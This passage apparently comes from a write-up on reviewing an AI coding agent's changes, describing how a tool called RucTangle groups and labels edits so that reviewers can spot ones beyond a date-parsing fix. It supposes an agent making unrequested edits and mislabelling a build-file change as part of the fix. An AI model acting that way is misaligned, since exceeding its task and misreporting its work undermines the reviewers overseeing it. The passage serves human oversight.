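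The arrangement doesn't depend entirely on the agent's judgement. If the agent had wrongly labelled the build edit as part of the date fix, the list of sensitive files would still put it first. The edit would also have no link to the parser, and the tests for the fix would still pass without it.

An extra edit inside the parser would be harder to spot. Suppose the agent had also made `parseDate` accept two-digit years. That code would be in the same file and group as the fix, and possibly in the same hunk, where a single label would cover both. RucTangle's agent can divide a change into smaller pieces, which could help if that agent detected the two purposes. Otherwise the reviewer would have to read those lines closely and check whether each was needed to resolve the customer's complaint.
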